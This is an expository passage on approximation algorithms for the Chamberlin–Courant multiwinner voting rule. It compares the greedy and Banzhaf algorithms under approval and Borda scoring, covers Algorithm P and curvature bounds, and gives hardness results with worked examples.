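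These results hold without assuming ETH, but they do not limit the share of voters that k members can satisfy. In Guruswami and Ren's construction, either a small committee satisfies every voter, or every committee up to a much larger size leaves at least one voter unsatisfied, possibly only one in a very large electorate. A committee that satisfies 99.9% of voters is almost optimal under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, even though it is not a set cover.

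### Voters who approve only a few candidates

The 1 − 1/e barrier does not apply to small committees when every voter approves at most d candidates, for small d. Piotr Skowron and Piotr Faliszewski showed that a ratio of 1 − ε is then possible, for any ε > 0, in FPT time with parameters k and d. The main idea is to consider only the ⌈dk/ε⌉ candidates with the most approvals.

To see why, suppose the best committee includes a candidate o outside this list. Remove o, and let W be the set of voters whom the other members satisfy. Each voter in W approves at most d candidates on the list, so some candidate on the list has at most d|W|/K supporters in W. That candidate has at least as many supporters overall as o, so replacing o with it loses at most d|W|/K ≤ d · OPT/K satisfied voters. After at most k replacements, every committee member is on the list, and the committee has lost at most dk ·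 OPT/K ≤ ε · OPT voters.

Checking every committee drawn from the list therefore finds one that scores at least 1 − ε of the optimum. With five seats, at most three approvals per voter and ε = 0.1, the list has 150 candidates, which gives about 592 million committees to check, whether the election has a thousand candidates or a million.

*Parameterized Approximation of Max k-Weight CSP* (Kar, Saha and Sahu, 2026) extends this to other rules for when a voter is satisfied. A similar algorithm exists if exactly one of the voter's approved candidates must be elected, but if at least two must be, no such algorithm achieves a ratio arbitrarily close to 1 unless FPT = W[1].

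### Limited overlap between ballots

Limiting the length of every ballot is stricter than necessary. It is enough that no d voters all approve the same d candidates. Some voters can then approve hundreds of candidates, as long as their ballots do not overlap too much. If we draw a graph with a line between each voter and each candidate they approve, the condition means that the graph contains no biclique, a group of d voters all connected to the same d candidates.

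Inamdar, Jana and colleagues (2026), in *FPT Approximations for Connected Maximum Coverage*, studied this case with the added requirement that the chosen sets form a connected network, as in some sensor systems. Ordinary elections are the special case where every pair of candidates is connected. Their algorithm reaches 1 − ε of the optimum in 2^(O(k²d/ε)) steps, times a polynomial in the input size. A second algorithm covers as much as the best k sets, using at most (1 + ε)k sets.

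Limited overlap between voters' approvals makes the problem much easier to approximate, but finding the best committee is still hard. Inamdar and colleagues proved that it is W[1]-hard even for ordinary elections in which no four voters all approve the same four candidates.

Kar and colleagues describe an even broader condition, a VC dimension bounded by a constant. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of voters such that, for every subset of the group, some candidate's supporters within the group are exactly that subset. Under this condition, an FPT algorithm can again reach 1 − ε of the optimum.

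### Candidates or voters on a line

Some elections have enough structure for an exact polynomial-time algorithm. In one such case, the candidates can be arranged on an axis so that every voter approves a consecutive run of them. This is the approval version of single-peaked preferences, for which Betzler and colleagues gave an exact algorithm.

Let A(j, i) be the most voters that i members can satisfy when j is the rightmost of them. Suppose the next member to the left is l. Any voter who approves both j and a member further left than l must also approve l, who stands between them. Adding j therefore satisfies exactly those new voters who approve j but not l, and

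A(j, i) = max over l to the left of j of [A(l, i − 1) + the number of voters who approve j but not l].

The values A(j, 1) are the candidates' approval totals. Once we have counted the voters for each pair of candidates, we can fill in the rest one seat at a time with about km² comparisons.

For example, suppose candidates a, b and c stand in that order. One voter approves only a, two approve a and b, two approve b and c, and one approves only c. Greedy first picks b, who has four supporters, and then adds a or c, which brings the number of satisfied voters to five. For two seats with c as the rightmost member, the formula gives 3 + 3 = 6 for {a, c} and 4 + 1 = 5 for {b, c}. The best committee is {a, c}, which satisfies all six voters.

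A similar method works if we can instead arrange the voters on an axis so that each candidate's supporters are consecutive. Each candidate then corresponds to an interval, and we need to choose k intervals that cover as many voters as possible. We can again build the best committee from left to right, because the number of new voters the next interval adds depends only on how far right the intervals already chosen reach.

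## Borda scores: why greedy does better than 1 − 1/e

Satisfaction is submodular for every scoring function, so greedy also reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum under Borda scores, but this guarantee is weak. With 100 candidates, 63% of the maximum satisfaction means that voters' representatives have an average rank of about 37. Skowron and colleagues point out that such a committee would meet the guarantee even if another committee gave every voter their first choice.

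Under Borda scores, greedy always does better than the 1 − 1/e guarantee once there are more than a few seats. Munagala and colleagues proved that it reaches at least 1 − 2/(k+1) of the optimum, where k is the number of seats, and this bound tends to 1 as k grows. With 100 candidates and ten seats, the average rank voters give their favourite member of greedy's committee is at most 18.4 in every election.

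### What a random committee achieves

Under Borda scores, even a random committee does well. If a voter ranks m candidates and we draw k of them at random, the voter's favorite among the k has an expected rank of (m+1)/(k+1). Munagala and colleagues give a short proof.

1. Mark m + 1 evenly spaced points on a circle and choose k + 1 of them at random.
2. Pick one of the chosen points at random as the start, and number all the other points from 1 to m, going clockwise. The numbers on the other k chosen points are the ranks of a random committee.
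3. The chosen points divide the circle into k + 1 gaps, whose lengths add up to m + 1. By symmetry, every gap has the same expected length, (m+1)/(k+1).
4. The length of the first gap after the start is the rank of the voter's favorite member.

The result doesn't depend on how the voter ranks the candidates, so (m+1)/(k+1) is also the expected average rank over all voters. We call this the random-committee benchmark. With 100 candidates and ten seats, it is 9.2. In the six-voter election with four candidates and two seats, it is 5/3. Of the six possible pairs, {a, b} has an average rank of 1, {a, c} and {b, c} have 1.5, and the three pairs with d have 2, so the mean over the six pairs is 5/3.

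Some committee must be at least as good as the average one, so the best committee's average rank never exceeds the benchmark. No smaller bound holds in every election. If there is one voter for each possible ranking, every committee of the same size has an average rank exactly equal to the benchmark. Elections with far fewer voters can come close to this bound. Munagala and colleagues show that with m(k+1)²/ε² voters who rank the candidates at random, there is a better than even chance that no committee beats the benchmark by more than a fraction ε. For 20 candidates, four seats and ε = 0.1, that is 50,000 voters.

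The expected total satisfaction from a random committee of k members is at least k/(k+1) of n(m − 1), the total when every voter gets their first choice. For ten seats, this is 91%. Approval ballots have no similar bound. If each voter approves one of 100 candidates, a random ten-member committee satisfies only 10% of the voters on average.

### Greedy's average rank is at most twice the benchmark

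The submodular proof compares greedy's next choice with the k members of the best committee, while Munagala and colleagues compare it with all the candidates not yet selected.

Let S be greedy's committee after t rounds. Let r_v be the rank of voter v's representative, and let D be the average of these ranks.

1. **One voter:** v prefers r_v − 1 candidates to the current representative, and none of them is on the committee. Electing the one in position j would improve v's rank by r_v − j. Over all these candidates, the improvements add up to (r_v − 1) + … + 2 + 1 = r_v(r_v − 1)/2.
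2. **Averaging:** there are m − t candidates without a seat, and greedy's choice lowers D at least as much as the average one does. So D falls by at least 1/(m − t) times the voters' average of r_v(r_v − 1)/2.
3. **Cauchy–Schwarz:** by this inequality, the average of the squares r_v² is at least D². So D falls by at least D(D − 1)/(2(m − t)).

After greedy elects c in the six-voter election, every voter's representative has rank 2. Adding a or b would lower the average rank by 1/2, and adding d would not lower it at all, so the average reduction over the three candidates is 1/3. This matches the formula, which gives 2 · 1/(2 · 3) = 1/3. Greedy adds a or b, so it lowers the average rank by 1/2.

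We now prove by induction that the average rank Dₖ after k rounds is at most 2(m+1)/(k+1). For k = 1 the bound is m + 1, and no rank exceeds m. For k ≥ 2, let D be the average rank after k − 1 rounds, and assume that D ≤ 2(m+1)/k.

If D is already at most 2(m+1)/(k+1), there is nothing to prove, because another member cannot raise it. Otherwise D is greater than (m+1)/k, since 2/(k+1) ≥ 1/k. Rearranging D ≥ (m+1)/k gives (D − 1)/(m − k + 1) ≥ D/(m+1). Step 3, with t = k − 1, then shows that the next round lowers D by at least D²/(2(m+1)), so

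Dₖ ≤ D − D²/(2(m+1)).

The right-hand side increases with D as long as D ≤ m + 1, so it is largest at D = 2(m+1)/k. There it equals 2(m+1)(1/k − 1/k²). Since 1/k − 1/k² = (k² − 1)/(k²(k + 1)) < 1/(k+1), the bound holds for k as well.

Greedy starts fast because of the square in this formula. If the average representative is halfway down the ballot, adding one member moves the average up by at least about an eighth of the list, however many seats there are. With k seats, the submodular argument guarantees only 1/k of the gap to the optimum, which is 1% in the first round when k = 100.

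The factor of 2 comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step, which is exact only if all voters give their representatives the same rank. When voters rank the candidates at random and there are many seats, these ranks vary so much that the average squared rank is about twice the square of the average rank. Each round then lowers D about twice as fast as in the proof, and greedy stays close to the benchmark.

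### From average rank to satisfaction

Munagala and colleagues give m points to a first choice and 1 point to a last choice. Average satisfaction is then m + 1 − D, which is at least (m+1)(1 − 2/(k+1)). No committee can have average satisfaction above m, so greedy achieves at least 1 − 2/(k+1) of the optimum.

The usual Borda scores are one point lower, which slightly changes every ratio. Average satisfaction is m − D, and the maximum is m − 1. From the bound on D,

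m − D ≥ (1 − 2/(k+1))(m − 1) + 1 − 4/(k+1).

The last two terms sum to at least 0 when k ≥ 3, so the same ratio holds. The claimed ratio is 0 for one seat and 1/3 for two seats, both below the submodular guarantee.

With three or more seats, the bound also provides a guarantee that the submodular one does not, because it measures greedy against the total when every voter gets their first choice. That total may be well above what any committee can achieve. A ten-member greedy committee therefore gives voters at least 81.8% of that total, whatever their preferences.

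For small committees, we can improve the bound by starting the induction from a tighter first-round bound. Greedy first elects the Borda winner, whose average rank is at most (m+1)/2, because that is the average over all candidates. If the bound after k − 1 rounds is b(m+1), with b ≥ 1/k, step 3 gives (b − b²/2)(m+1) after k rounds. Starting from b = 1/2, the bound is (3/8)(m+1) after two rounds and (39/128)(m+1) after three. The resulting ratio is 1 minus the coefficient of m + 1.

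| k | Submodular guarantee | 1 − 2/(k+1) | Starting from the Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.333 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.500 | 0.695 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.600 | 0.742 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.667 | 0.775 |
| 6 | 0.665 | 0.714 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.818 | 0.861 |
| 20 | 0.642 | 0.905 | 0.920 |

The simple formula gives a stronger guarantee than submodularity from six seats upward, and the refined version does from four. For a parliament of 460 members, the simple formula gives a guarantee of 99.6%, compared with 63.3% from submodularity.

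With two seats, the submodular guarantee of 75% is the best possible even under Borda scores. Suppose there are four voters and 101 candidates. Two voters rank a first and b last, the other two rank b first and a last, and all four rank c 50th. Within each pair, the two voters list the other 98 candidates in opposite orders, so none of these has more than 200 points. Candidates a and b have 200 points each and c has 204, so greedy starts with c. It then adds a or b, for a total of 302 points. The committee {a, b} gives everyone their first choice, for a total of 400, so greedy reaches 75.5% of the optimum. With more candidates, the same construction brings the ratio as close to 75% as we like.

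### An election where greedy does worse than chance

The theorem bounds greedy's average rank by twice the expected average rank of a random committee, so it does not show that greedy does better than choosing at random. Greedy can do much worse. Munagala and colleagues constructed an election in which its average rank is more than 1.962 times the random committee's expected average rank, so the constant 2 in their theorem is nearly the best possible.

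Picture the voters standing in a circle. There are two kinds of candidates.

- Most candidates are dummies. The electorate includes every possible ordering of them, so they are all equally attractive to greedy, and each offers only an average improvement.
- The k critical candidates are the ones greedy elects. The first of them stands fairly high with every voter. Each of the others stands high with a short run of neighboring voters and last with everyone else.

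The runs follow one another around the circle in a spiral. In each full turn, every voter meets one new critical candidate, whose rank is about 0.618 (the inverse of the golden ratio) times that of the voter's previous one. The runs are just long enough that the next critical candidate on the spiral adds as much satisfaction as a dummy would, and no later one adds more. Greedy therefore elects the critical candidates in order along the spiral and never elects a dummy.

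This wastes most of the seats, because each turn gives every voter a better representative, so the members from earlier turns no longer represent anyone. The runs become shorter as the ranks improve, so each turn needs about 1.618 times as many members as the previous one. When greedy finishes the last turn, only the members from that turn, about 38% of the committee, represent any voters.

The spiral is effective because it keeps the ranks that voters give their current representatives close together. At any moment, the worst-served voter's rank is only 1.618 times the best-served voter's, and the average squared rank is 1.9% above the square of the average. The Cauchy–Schwarz step therefore loses little, and 2/1.019 gives the constant 1.962.

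The effect on satisfaction is small. In such an election with 1,000 seats, greedy loses about 0.2% of the highest conceivable satisfaction, and a random committee loses about 0.1%. A related sequential method, Banzhaf's algorithm, always does at least as well as the benchmark.

### Voters who are easy to please

The proof for Borda scores uses exact sums of ranks, but greedy does well mainly because a voter who misses their first choice still gets almost as many points from their second, third or tenth. In the approval elections where greedy reaches only 63% of the optimal score, a voter without an approved representative gets nothing.

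Skowron, Faliszewski and Lang (2014), in *Finding a Collective Set of Items*, turned this into a condition on ballots. Let U be the highest score that any voter gives to any candidate. Voters are (β, γ)-non-finicky if each gives at least βU points to at least γm candidates. We call these candidates acceptable to the voter.

Suppose we ignore the exact scores and elect, in each round, the candidate who is acceptable to the most voters without an acceptable representative. Each of these voters has at least γm acceptable candidates, all without a seat. On average, a candidate is therefore acceptable to at least a fraction γ of these voters, and the best candidate is acceptable to at least as many. After k rounds, at most a fraction (1 − γ)ᵏ of all voters have no acceptable representative. The others get at least βU points each, and the optimum is at most nU, so the committee reaches at least

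β(1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ)

of the optimum.

The ordinary greedy algorithm achieves the same ratio. If a voter's current satisfaction u is below βU, at least γm candidates would each raise it by at least βU − u. The average marginal gain is therefore at least γ(nβU − f(S)), and each round reduces the distance to nβU by at least a fraction γ. Greedy does not use β or γ, so its guarantee is the best that any valid pair gives.

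This is the submodular argument with a different target and rate. In the submodular argument the rate is 1/k, so with more seats each round closes a smaller fraction of the remaining distance. Here the rate γ depends only on the ballots, so every additional seat closes the same fraction. With many seats, only the factor β remains in the guarantee.

For Borda scores we can choose where to draw the line. If the top q candidates count as acceptable, then γ = q/m, and each of them is worth at least m − q of the m − 1 points for a first choice, which is at least a fraction 1 − γ. The ratio is therefore at least

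(1 − γ)(1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ).

A longer list of acceptable candidates makes it easier to reach every voter but lowers the first factor. With ten seats, the best list is about the top 21% of candidates, which guarantees 71.5%. With 100 seats, it is about the top 4.5%, which guarantees 94.5%.

The theorem of Munagala and colleagues gives 81.8% and 98.0% in these two cases. Their bound is stronger than the single-threshold bound, which gives a first choice and a barely acceptable candidate the same value. Their sum 1 + 2 + … + (r_v − 1) counts the value of crossing every threshold at once. Still, one threshold is enough to show why the ratio tends to 1.

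The coverage problem derived from a Borda election shows the same point. Hard approval elections require short ballots, but the approval ballots derived from a Borda ranking contain half of the candidates on average. Only a few of these ballots are short, so leaving the voters who cast them unsatisfied lowers the total score only slightly.

### Algorithm P and the approximation scheme

Skowron and colleagues had used a single threshold for Borda scores before Munagala and colleagues analyzed greedy. Their Algorithm P works as follows.

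1. Calculate w, the positive number for which w · e^w = k. This is Lambert's W function of k, and it grows slightly more slowly than the natural logarithm.
2. Treat each voter as approving the top mw/k candidates, rounded up.
3. Fill the k seats with the greedy algorithm for approval ballots, and let every voter's favorite member represent them.

Here γ is about w/k, so after k rounds the fraction of voters without an approved representative is at most (1 − w/k)ᵏ ≤ e^(−w) = w/k. Each other voter loses at most a fraction w/k of the points for their first choice. The choice of w makes these two bounds equal, so the ratio is at least (1 − w/k)² ≥ 1 − 2w/k.

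With ten seats, w is 1.75 and this formula gives 65%, about the same as the submodular guarantee. It gives 93% for 100 seats and 98% for 460. The shortfall is on the order of (ln k)/k, compared with 2/k for ordinary greedy. Algorithm P was the best approximation algorithm known for Borda scores until Munagala and colleagues showed that ordinary greedy, which is older and simpler, has a better guarantee.

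The first polynomial-time approximation scheme for the Chamberlin–Courant rule with Borda scores uses Algorithm P. Such a scheme provides, for every ε > 0, a polynomial-time algorithm with ratio 1 − ε. If k is large enough that 2w/k is at most ε, we run Algorithm P. Otherwise k is below a constant that depends only on ε, so we can check every committee in polynomial time.

Algorithm P achieves a ratio of 90% when there are at least 60 seats, and ordinary greedy achieves it when there are at least 19. The exhaustive search for smaller committees takes polynomial time but is infeasible in practice, since there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 18 candidates out of 100.

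*Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) describes greedy as an approximation scheme. Strictly speaking, it is one only when combined with the exhaustive search, because with two seats greedy alone may achieve little more than 75% of the optimum, however much running time we allow.

Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm achieves a constant ratio for the single worst-off voter. But Skowron and colleagues show that if we ignore a small fraction δ of voters, Algorithm P can give everyone else a representative from about their top m ln(1/δ)/k candidates, using that number as its threshold. With 100 candidates and ten seats, at least 95% of voters then have a representative from their top 30. With 6,000 candidates and 460 seats, at least 99% have one from their top 60.

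### Ballots that rank only a few candidates

Voters can't rank 6,000 candidates, so in practice they submit truncated ballots, which list only their favorites in order. Algorithm P suits these ballots well because it uses only information about which candidates each voter ranks near the top.

Suppose each voter ranks Q candidates. Skowron and colleagues show that if Q is at most mw/k, using Q as the threshold gives a ratio of at least

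((m − Q)/(m − 1)) · (1 − e^(−Qk/m)).

The guarantee measures satisfaction by voters' full rankings, including the parts they did not submit. In an election the size of the Polish parliament's, with 460 seats and about 6,000 candidates, voters need to rank only about 30 candidates, or 0.5% of the list, for a guarantee of roughly 90%. If they rank 80, the guarantee is over 98%.

Ordinary greedy has the same guarantee if we give every unlisted candidate 0 points. The top Q candidates are still worth at least m − Q points each, so the argument for non-finicky voters applies. Scoring unlisted candidates as 0 may underestimate a voter's satisfaction but never overestimates it.

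The important quantity is Qk/m, the number of committee members a voter would expect to find on their ballot if the committee were random. When it is small, the guarantee is poor. With 100 candidates and ten seats, the guarantee is only 59% if each voter ranks ten candidates, and 72% if each ranks 20. A large assembly can therefore get the same guarantee as a small committee with ballots that rank a much smaller share of the candidates.

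### Other scoring functions

Under t-approval, β = 1 and γ = t/m, so the ratio is at least 1 − (1 − t/m)ᵏ, which is better than 1 − 1/e whenever tk ≥ m. With 6,000 candidates and 460 seats, 14 approvals per voter are enough. In Feige's hard elections, extended to t-approval, tk is much smaller than m, so this bound is close to 0.

The scores do not have to fall in equal steps, as Borda scores do. If we square them, position r is worth (m − r)² points. Each candidate in the top fraction γ is worth at least (1 − γ)² of the maximum, so the ratio is at least (1 − γ)²(1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ). With 100 seats, the best choice of γ guarantees 90.6%. For any fixed power, the ratio likewise tends to 1 as k grows. The argument relies on a candidate near the top, measured as a share of the whole list, being worth nearly as much as the first choice.

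Steeper scores, such as 1/r points for position r, fail this test. A second choice is then worth half as much as a first choice, however many candidates there are. If the top q candidates count as acceptable, then β = 1/q and γ = q/m. Since 1 − (1 − γ)ᵏ ≤ kγ, the guarantee is at most k/m. With 460 seats and 6,000 candidates, this is less than 8%, so the submodular guarantee of 63% is better.

An election can be easy even when the bound is poor. The steepest scoring function gives 1 point to a voter's first choice and nothing to any other candidate. The bound for non-finicky voters is again at most k/m, but the best committee is the k candidates with the most first places, and greedy finds it. Feige's theorem covers t-approval for suitable values of t that grow with the election, but it does not settle what ratio is possible for scores such as 1/r.

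### Why curvature does not explain the gain

There is a standard way to improve the 1 − 1/e guarantee for particular submodular functions. It measures how far a candidate's marginal gain can fall as the committee grows. Conforti (1984), in *Submodular set functions, matroids and the greedy algorithm*, a paper with Gérard Cornuejols, introduced this measure, called total curvature. To calculate it, we compare what each candidate j adds to the committee of all other candidates with what j adds to an empty committee. If C is the set of all candidates, the curvature is

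κ = 1 − min over j of [f(C) − f(C without j)] / f({j}),

where j ranges over candidates with a positive total score. Submodularity ensures that the last position to join is the worst for every candidate, so no larger fall is possible.

If the curvature κ is 0, the function is modular and greedy is optimal. *Submodularity and Curvature* (Vondrák, 2010) states that, in general, greedy reaches at least (1 − e^(−κ))/κ of the optimum. This bound is 79% for κ = 0.5 and falls to 1 − 1/e for κ = 1.

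It would be natural to expect Borda scores to have low curvature, since greedy does so well on them. Their curvature is in fact almost as high as possible. When all the candidates are elected, every voter has their first choice. Removing j affects only the voters who rank j first, and each of them moves to their second choice and loses a single point. But on an empty committee, j adds m − 1 points for each of these voters, and possibly more from others. The fraction in the formula is therefore at most 1/(m − 1), so

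κ ≥ 1 − 1/(m − 1).

With 100 candidates, the curvature is at least 0.99, so the bound it gives is at most 63.5%. If some candidate has a positive score but no first places, as c does in the six-voter election, the curvature is 1 and the bound is no better than 1 − 1/e.

Vondrák also defined a less demanding measure, curvature with respect to the optimum, which depends only on how much value other candidates keep when we add them to the best committee. He proved the same formula with this measure for continuous greedy, an algorithm that builds up a fractional committee in many small steps and then rounds it. The 1 − 1/e guarantee is then tight only when adding other candidates to the best committee gains almost nothing.

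This is normal for large committees under Borda scores. The best committee's average rank is at most (m+1)/(k+1), so adding all the other candidates to it gains at most (m − k)/(k+1) points per voter. Those candidates alone would give each voter at least m − k − 1 points, because at most k committee members can rank above the voter's favorite among them. With 100 candidates and ten seats, adding them to the best committee therefore gains at most 9.2% of the points they would give alone. The curvature with respect to the optimum is then at least 0.908, so the formula guarantees at most 65.7%, while ordinary greedy reaches at least 81.8%.

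Both measures count overlap between candidates as harmful. This is reasonable for approval ballots, where two members who satisfy the same voters may leave other voters with nothing. Under Borda scores, candidates overlap heavily because each gives some points to nearly every voter, so most candidates would add little to a good committee. The same overlap is why greedy's early choices do so little harm: a voter who does not get their favorite has many close substitutes, and greedy needs to elect only one of them.

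## The best possible ratio for Borda scores, and the dissatisfaction version

Under Borda scores, the greedy algorithm's average rank can be almost twice the random-committee benchmark of (m+1)/(k+1). The Banzhaf algorithm, which is nearly as simple, never exceeds the benchmark. Under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an average rank noticeably below the benchmark.

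### The Banzhaf algorithm

The greedy algorithm chooses each member as if the election ended with that round. It therefore starts with the Borda winner however many seats there are, even if later members leave that candidate representing nobody. The Banzhaf algorithm takes the empty seats into account. In each round, it calculates the expected average rank for every remaining candidate c if c joined the committee and the remaining seats were filled at random. It then adds the candidate with the lowest expected rank.

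In the six-voter election, three voters rank the candidates a, c, d, b and the other three rank them b, c, d, a. For two seats, the first round looks like this.

| First member | Average rank with each possible partner | Expected average rank |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 with b, 1.5 with c, 2 with d | 1.5 |
| b | 1 with a, 1.5 with c, 2 with d | 1.5 |
| c | 1.5 with a, 1.5 with b, 2 with d | 1.67 |
| d | 2 with anyone | 2 |

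The algorithm elects a or b, then adds the other and reaches the optimum. The greedy algorithm starts with c and ends with an average rank of 1.5.

Munagala and colleagues proved that the Banzhaf algorithm always does at least as well as the benchmark. Let E(T) be the expected average rank when the members of T have seats and a random draw fills the remaining seats.

1. Before the first round, the whole committee is random, so E(∅) = (m+1)/(k+1).
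2. Drawing all the remaining members at once is the same as drawing one and then the others. So E(T) is the average of E(T ∪ {c}) over all candidates c outside T.
3. The lowest of these values is at most their average, so electing the candidate with the lowest value never raises E.
4. After k rounds there is nothing left to draw, and E(T) is the committee's actual average rank. It is therefore at most (m+1)/(k+1).

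Average satisfaction is then at least m − (m+1)/(k+1), which is at least k/(k+1) of the m − 1 points for a first choice. The ratio is therefore at least 1 − 1/(k+1). With ten seats this is 90.9%, while the best bound for greedy is 86.1%. With two seats it is only 66.7%, less than the 75% that submodularity guarantees for greedy.

Skowron and colleagues credit Oren with noting that a random committee reaches this ratio on average, but they saw little reason to pursue the idea because they already had a deterministic approximation scheme.

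### Steeper scores in the early rounds

We can calculate the expected ranks without going through every possible committee. Suppose that, once c has joined, voter v's best member has rank r, and a random draw will fill q more seats from the M candidates left. For any i below r, v's final representative ranks lower than position i exactly when the draw misses all of v's top i candidates. The probability of this is C(M − i, q)/C(M, q), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. Adding these probabilities for i = 0 to r − 1 gives v's expected rank:

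(M + 1)/(q + 1) − C(M − r + 1, q + 1)/C(M, q).

Only the last term depends on which candidate joins. Each round is therefore a greedy round in which a representative in position r is worth C(M − r + 1, q + 1) points. In the last round q is 0, and these points differ from Borda scores only by a constant. In earlier rounds they fall much faster as r increases. With 100 candidates and ten seats, a tenth choice is worth 91% as much as a first choice under Borda scores, but only 37% as much in the Banzhaf algorithm's first round, because the nine random members will often include someone just as good as a tenth choice.

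The difference between the two algorithms can be large, as in this election adapted from an example by Munagala and colleagues. There are ten seats and 1,000 candidates. Each tenth of the electorate has its own first choice, whom all the other voters rank among their last nine. The other 990 candidates fill the middle of the ballots in every possible order.

Electing the ten first choices would give an average rank of 1, and the Banzhaf algorithm elects all ten. The greedy algorithm fills at least its first eight seats from the 990 middle candidates, because each one improves the representation of voters in every group. Its committee has an average rank of about 90, hardly better than the benchmark of 91.

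### Where the algorithm comes from

*Effective Heuristics for Committee Scoring Rules* (Faliszewski, Lackner and colleagues, 2018) proposed the original version for a broad class of voting rules. It treats an election as a cooperative game in which the candidates are players and a committee's score is the payoff its members earn together. A player's Banzhaf value in such a game is the average amount the player adds to the payoff of a random coalition. John Banzhaf used this idea in 1965 to study power in weighted voting.

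Munagala and colleagues describe their algorithm as the same as the one above, but the definitions differ slightly. The 2018 version elects the candidate who would add the most to a random committee that doesn't already include them, whereas the version above chooses candidates by the final result. The 2018 version can fall short of the benchmark.

Suppose there are six candidates and two seats, every voter ranks x third, and the other five candidates appear in every possible order. Adding x to one other candidate would lower the average rank by 1.2 on average, compared with 1.16 for each of the others. The 2018 version therefore elects x first and ends with an average rank of 2.4, above the benchmark of 2.33. Any two candidates other than x would give 2.3.

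Both versions require the number of seats in advance. Greedy does not, so an organizer can extend its committee later without removing anyone. But Munagala and colleagues proved that in some elections, any method that only adds members exceeds the benchmark by more than 1.5% for at least one of the committee sizes one and two, even with unlimited computing time.

The example has moderate and divisive candidates. Every voter ranks the moderates between about 38% and 55% of the way down the ballot, and the divisive candidates above or below them. A moderate is the best choice for a single seat, but the best pair is two divisive candidates.

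### Why no efficient algorithm has a better ratio

Munagala and colleagues also proved a matching limit. Unless NP = ZPP, no polynomial-time algorithm for Borda scores achieves a ratio of 1 − c/(k+1) for any constant c below 1. ZPP is the class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve without error in polynomial expected time, and most researchers believe it contains no NP-hard problems.

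The proof starts from the approval elections in Feige's theorem, where each of the z candidates has exactly n/k supporters. It is NP-hard to tell whether some k candidates satisfy every voter or no k candidates satisfy more than three quarters of the voters. Munagala and colleagues turn such an election into one with ranked ballots.

1. Add a very large number of dummy candidates, many more than kz.
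2. Replace each voter with many copies. Each copy ranks the candidates the voter approves at the top and the other original candidates at the bottom.
3. Fill the middle of each ballot with the dummies, in an independent random order.

If some k original candidates satisfy everyone, electing them gives every voter a representative in the top z positions.

Now suppose that no k candidates satisfy more than three quarters of the voters, and take any committee with d dummies and k − d original candidates. The original candidates leave at least a quarter of the voters without an approved member. They also leave at least a fraction d/k without one, because each has only n/k supporters. These voters depend on the dummies. Since the dummies' order is random, the best of d dummies has an average rank of about m/(d+1). With enough copies of each voter, no choice of d dummies does noticeably better.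 The average rank over all voters is therefore at least about

max(1/4, d/k) · m/(d+1).

If d + 1 is at most (k+1)/4, the fraction 1/4 makes this at least m/(k+1). If d is larger and k is large, the fraction d/k makes it nearly m/(k+1). Either way, no committee does much better than the benchmark.

For example, with 100 seats, 1,000 original candidates and 100 million dummies, the best average rank is either at most 1,000 or at least about 960,000. An algorithm whose ratio beat 1 − 1/(k+1) by more than a vanishing amount would have to return a committee clearly below the benchmark whenever an average rank of at most 1,000 is possible, so it would solve Feige's problem. The assumption is NP ≠ ZPP instead of P ≠ NP because the construction uses random orders, which have a small chance of producing an unusually good set of dummies.

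This does not contradict the approximation scheme for Borda scores, which reaches 1 − ε for any fixed ε. To guarantee 99%, we can run the Banzhaf algorithm when there are at least 99 seats. When there are fewer, we can check every committee, which takes polynomial time because the number of seats is at most 98.

The hardness result concerns a target that rises with the number of seats, such as 99.5% for 99 seats and 99.95% for 999, so there is no fixed committee size above which the Banzhaf algorithm meets it. The result does rule out a fully polynomial scheme, whose running time would also be polynomial in 1/ε, because such a scheme could set ε to 1/(2(k+1)) and beat the limit.

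### The same winners, a different ratio

Minimizing dissatisfaction gives the same winning committees as maximizing satisfaction, but an approximation guarantee means something different. An algorithm for the dissatisfaction version has factor ρ ≥ 1 if the committee it returns always has at most ρ times the minimum dissatisfaction.

In many papers, a first choice counts as 0, a second as 1, and so on. On this scale, the best committee in the six-voter election has a total dissatisfaction of 0 and greedy's committee has 3, so no finite approximation factor can hold for greedy. If we count from 1 instead, the average ranks are 1 and 1.5, a factor of 1.5. The table below compares the two measures in three elections where some committee gives every voter their first choice.

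| Election | Greedy's share of optimal satisfaction | Greedy's average rank | Best average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six voters, four candidates | 83.3% | 1.5 | 1 |
| The same, with 96 more candidates at the bottom of every ballot | 99.5% | 1.5 | 1 |
| Ten groups with different first choices, 1,000 candidates | 91% | about 90 | 1 |

With 100 candidates, a committee can meet the 63% guarantee for satisfaction while voters rank their representatives about 37th on average, even when another committee would give everyone their first choice. Skowron and colleagues point out that a constant-factor guarantee for dissatisfaction would prevent this. If the minimum dissatisfaction is 0, any constant multiple of it is also 0, so the algorithm would have to find a perfect committee whenever one exists.

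With full rankings, a perfect committee is easy to find. We only need to check whether the voters have at most k different first choices. The hard cases are those where the best committee is excellent but not perfect.

With approval ballots, dissatisfaction is the number of voters who approve of no committee member. Deciding whether it can be 0 is the set cover problem, so no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum dissatisfaction within any finite factor unless P = NP. Young notes that this holds even if the algorithm may elect up to (1 − ε) ln n times as many members.

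### No constant factor for ranked ballots

Skowron and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum Borda dissatisfaction within a constant factor. The same holds for every other dissatisfaction function that is 0 for a voter's top choice, increases with each lower position, and doesn't change when candidates are added to the bottom of the list.

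The proof starts from the vertex cover problem, which asks whether some k vertices of a graph include at least one end of every edge. Suppose an algorithm has approximation factor ρ, which we can take to be a whole number, and the graph has n edges. For Borda dissatisfaction, we construct the election as follows.

- Each edge becomes a voter.
- Each vertex becomes a block of ρn candidates, one of whom is the vertex's delegate.
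- The voter for the edge between vertices i and j ranks i's delegate first and j's delegate second. The rest of j's block comes next, followed by all other candidates.

If k vertices cover every edge, electing their delegates gives each voter their first or second choice. The minimum total dissatisfaction is then at most n, so the algorithm must return a committee whose total dissatisfaction is at most ρn.

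Conversely, suppose it returns such a committee. If a voter's representative were ranked below the rest of j's block, that voter alone would contribute at least ρn + 1. So every representative must come from the block of one of the edge's two ends. The vertices whose blocks contain committee members then cover every edge, and there are at most k such vertices, so the algorithm would solve the vertex cover problem.

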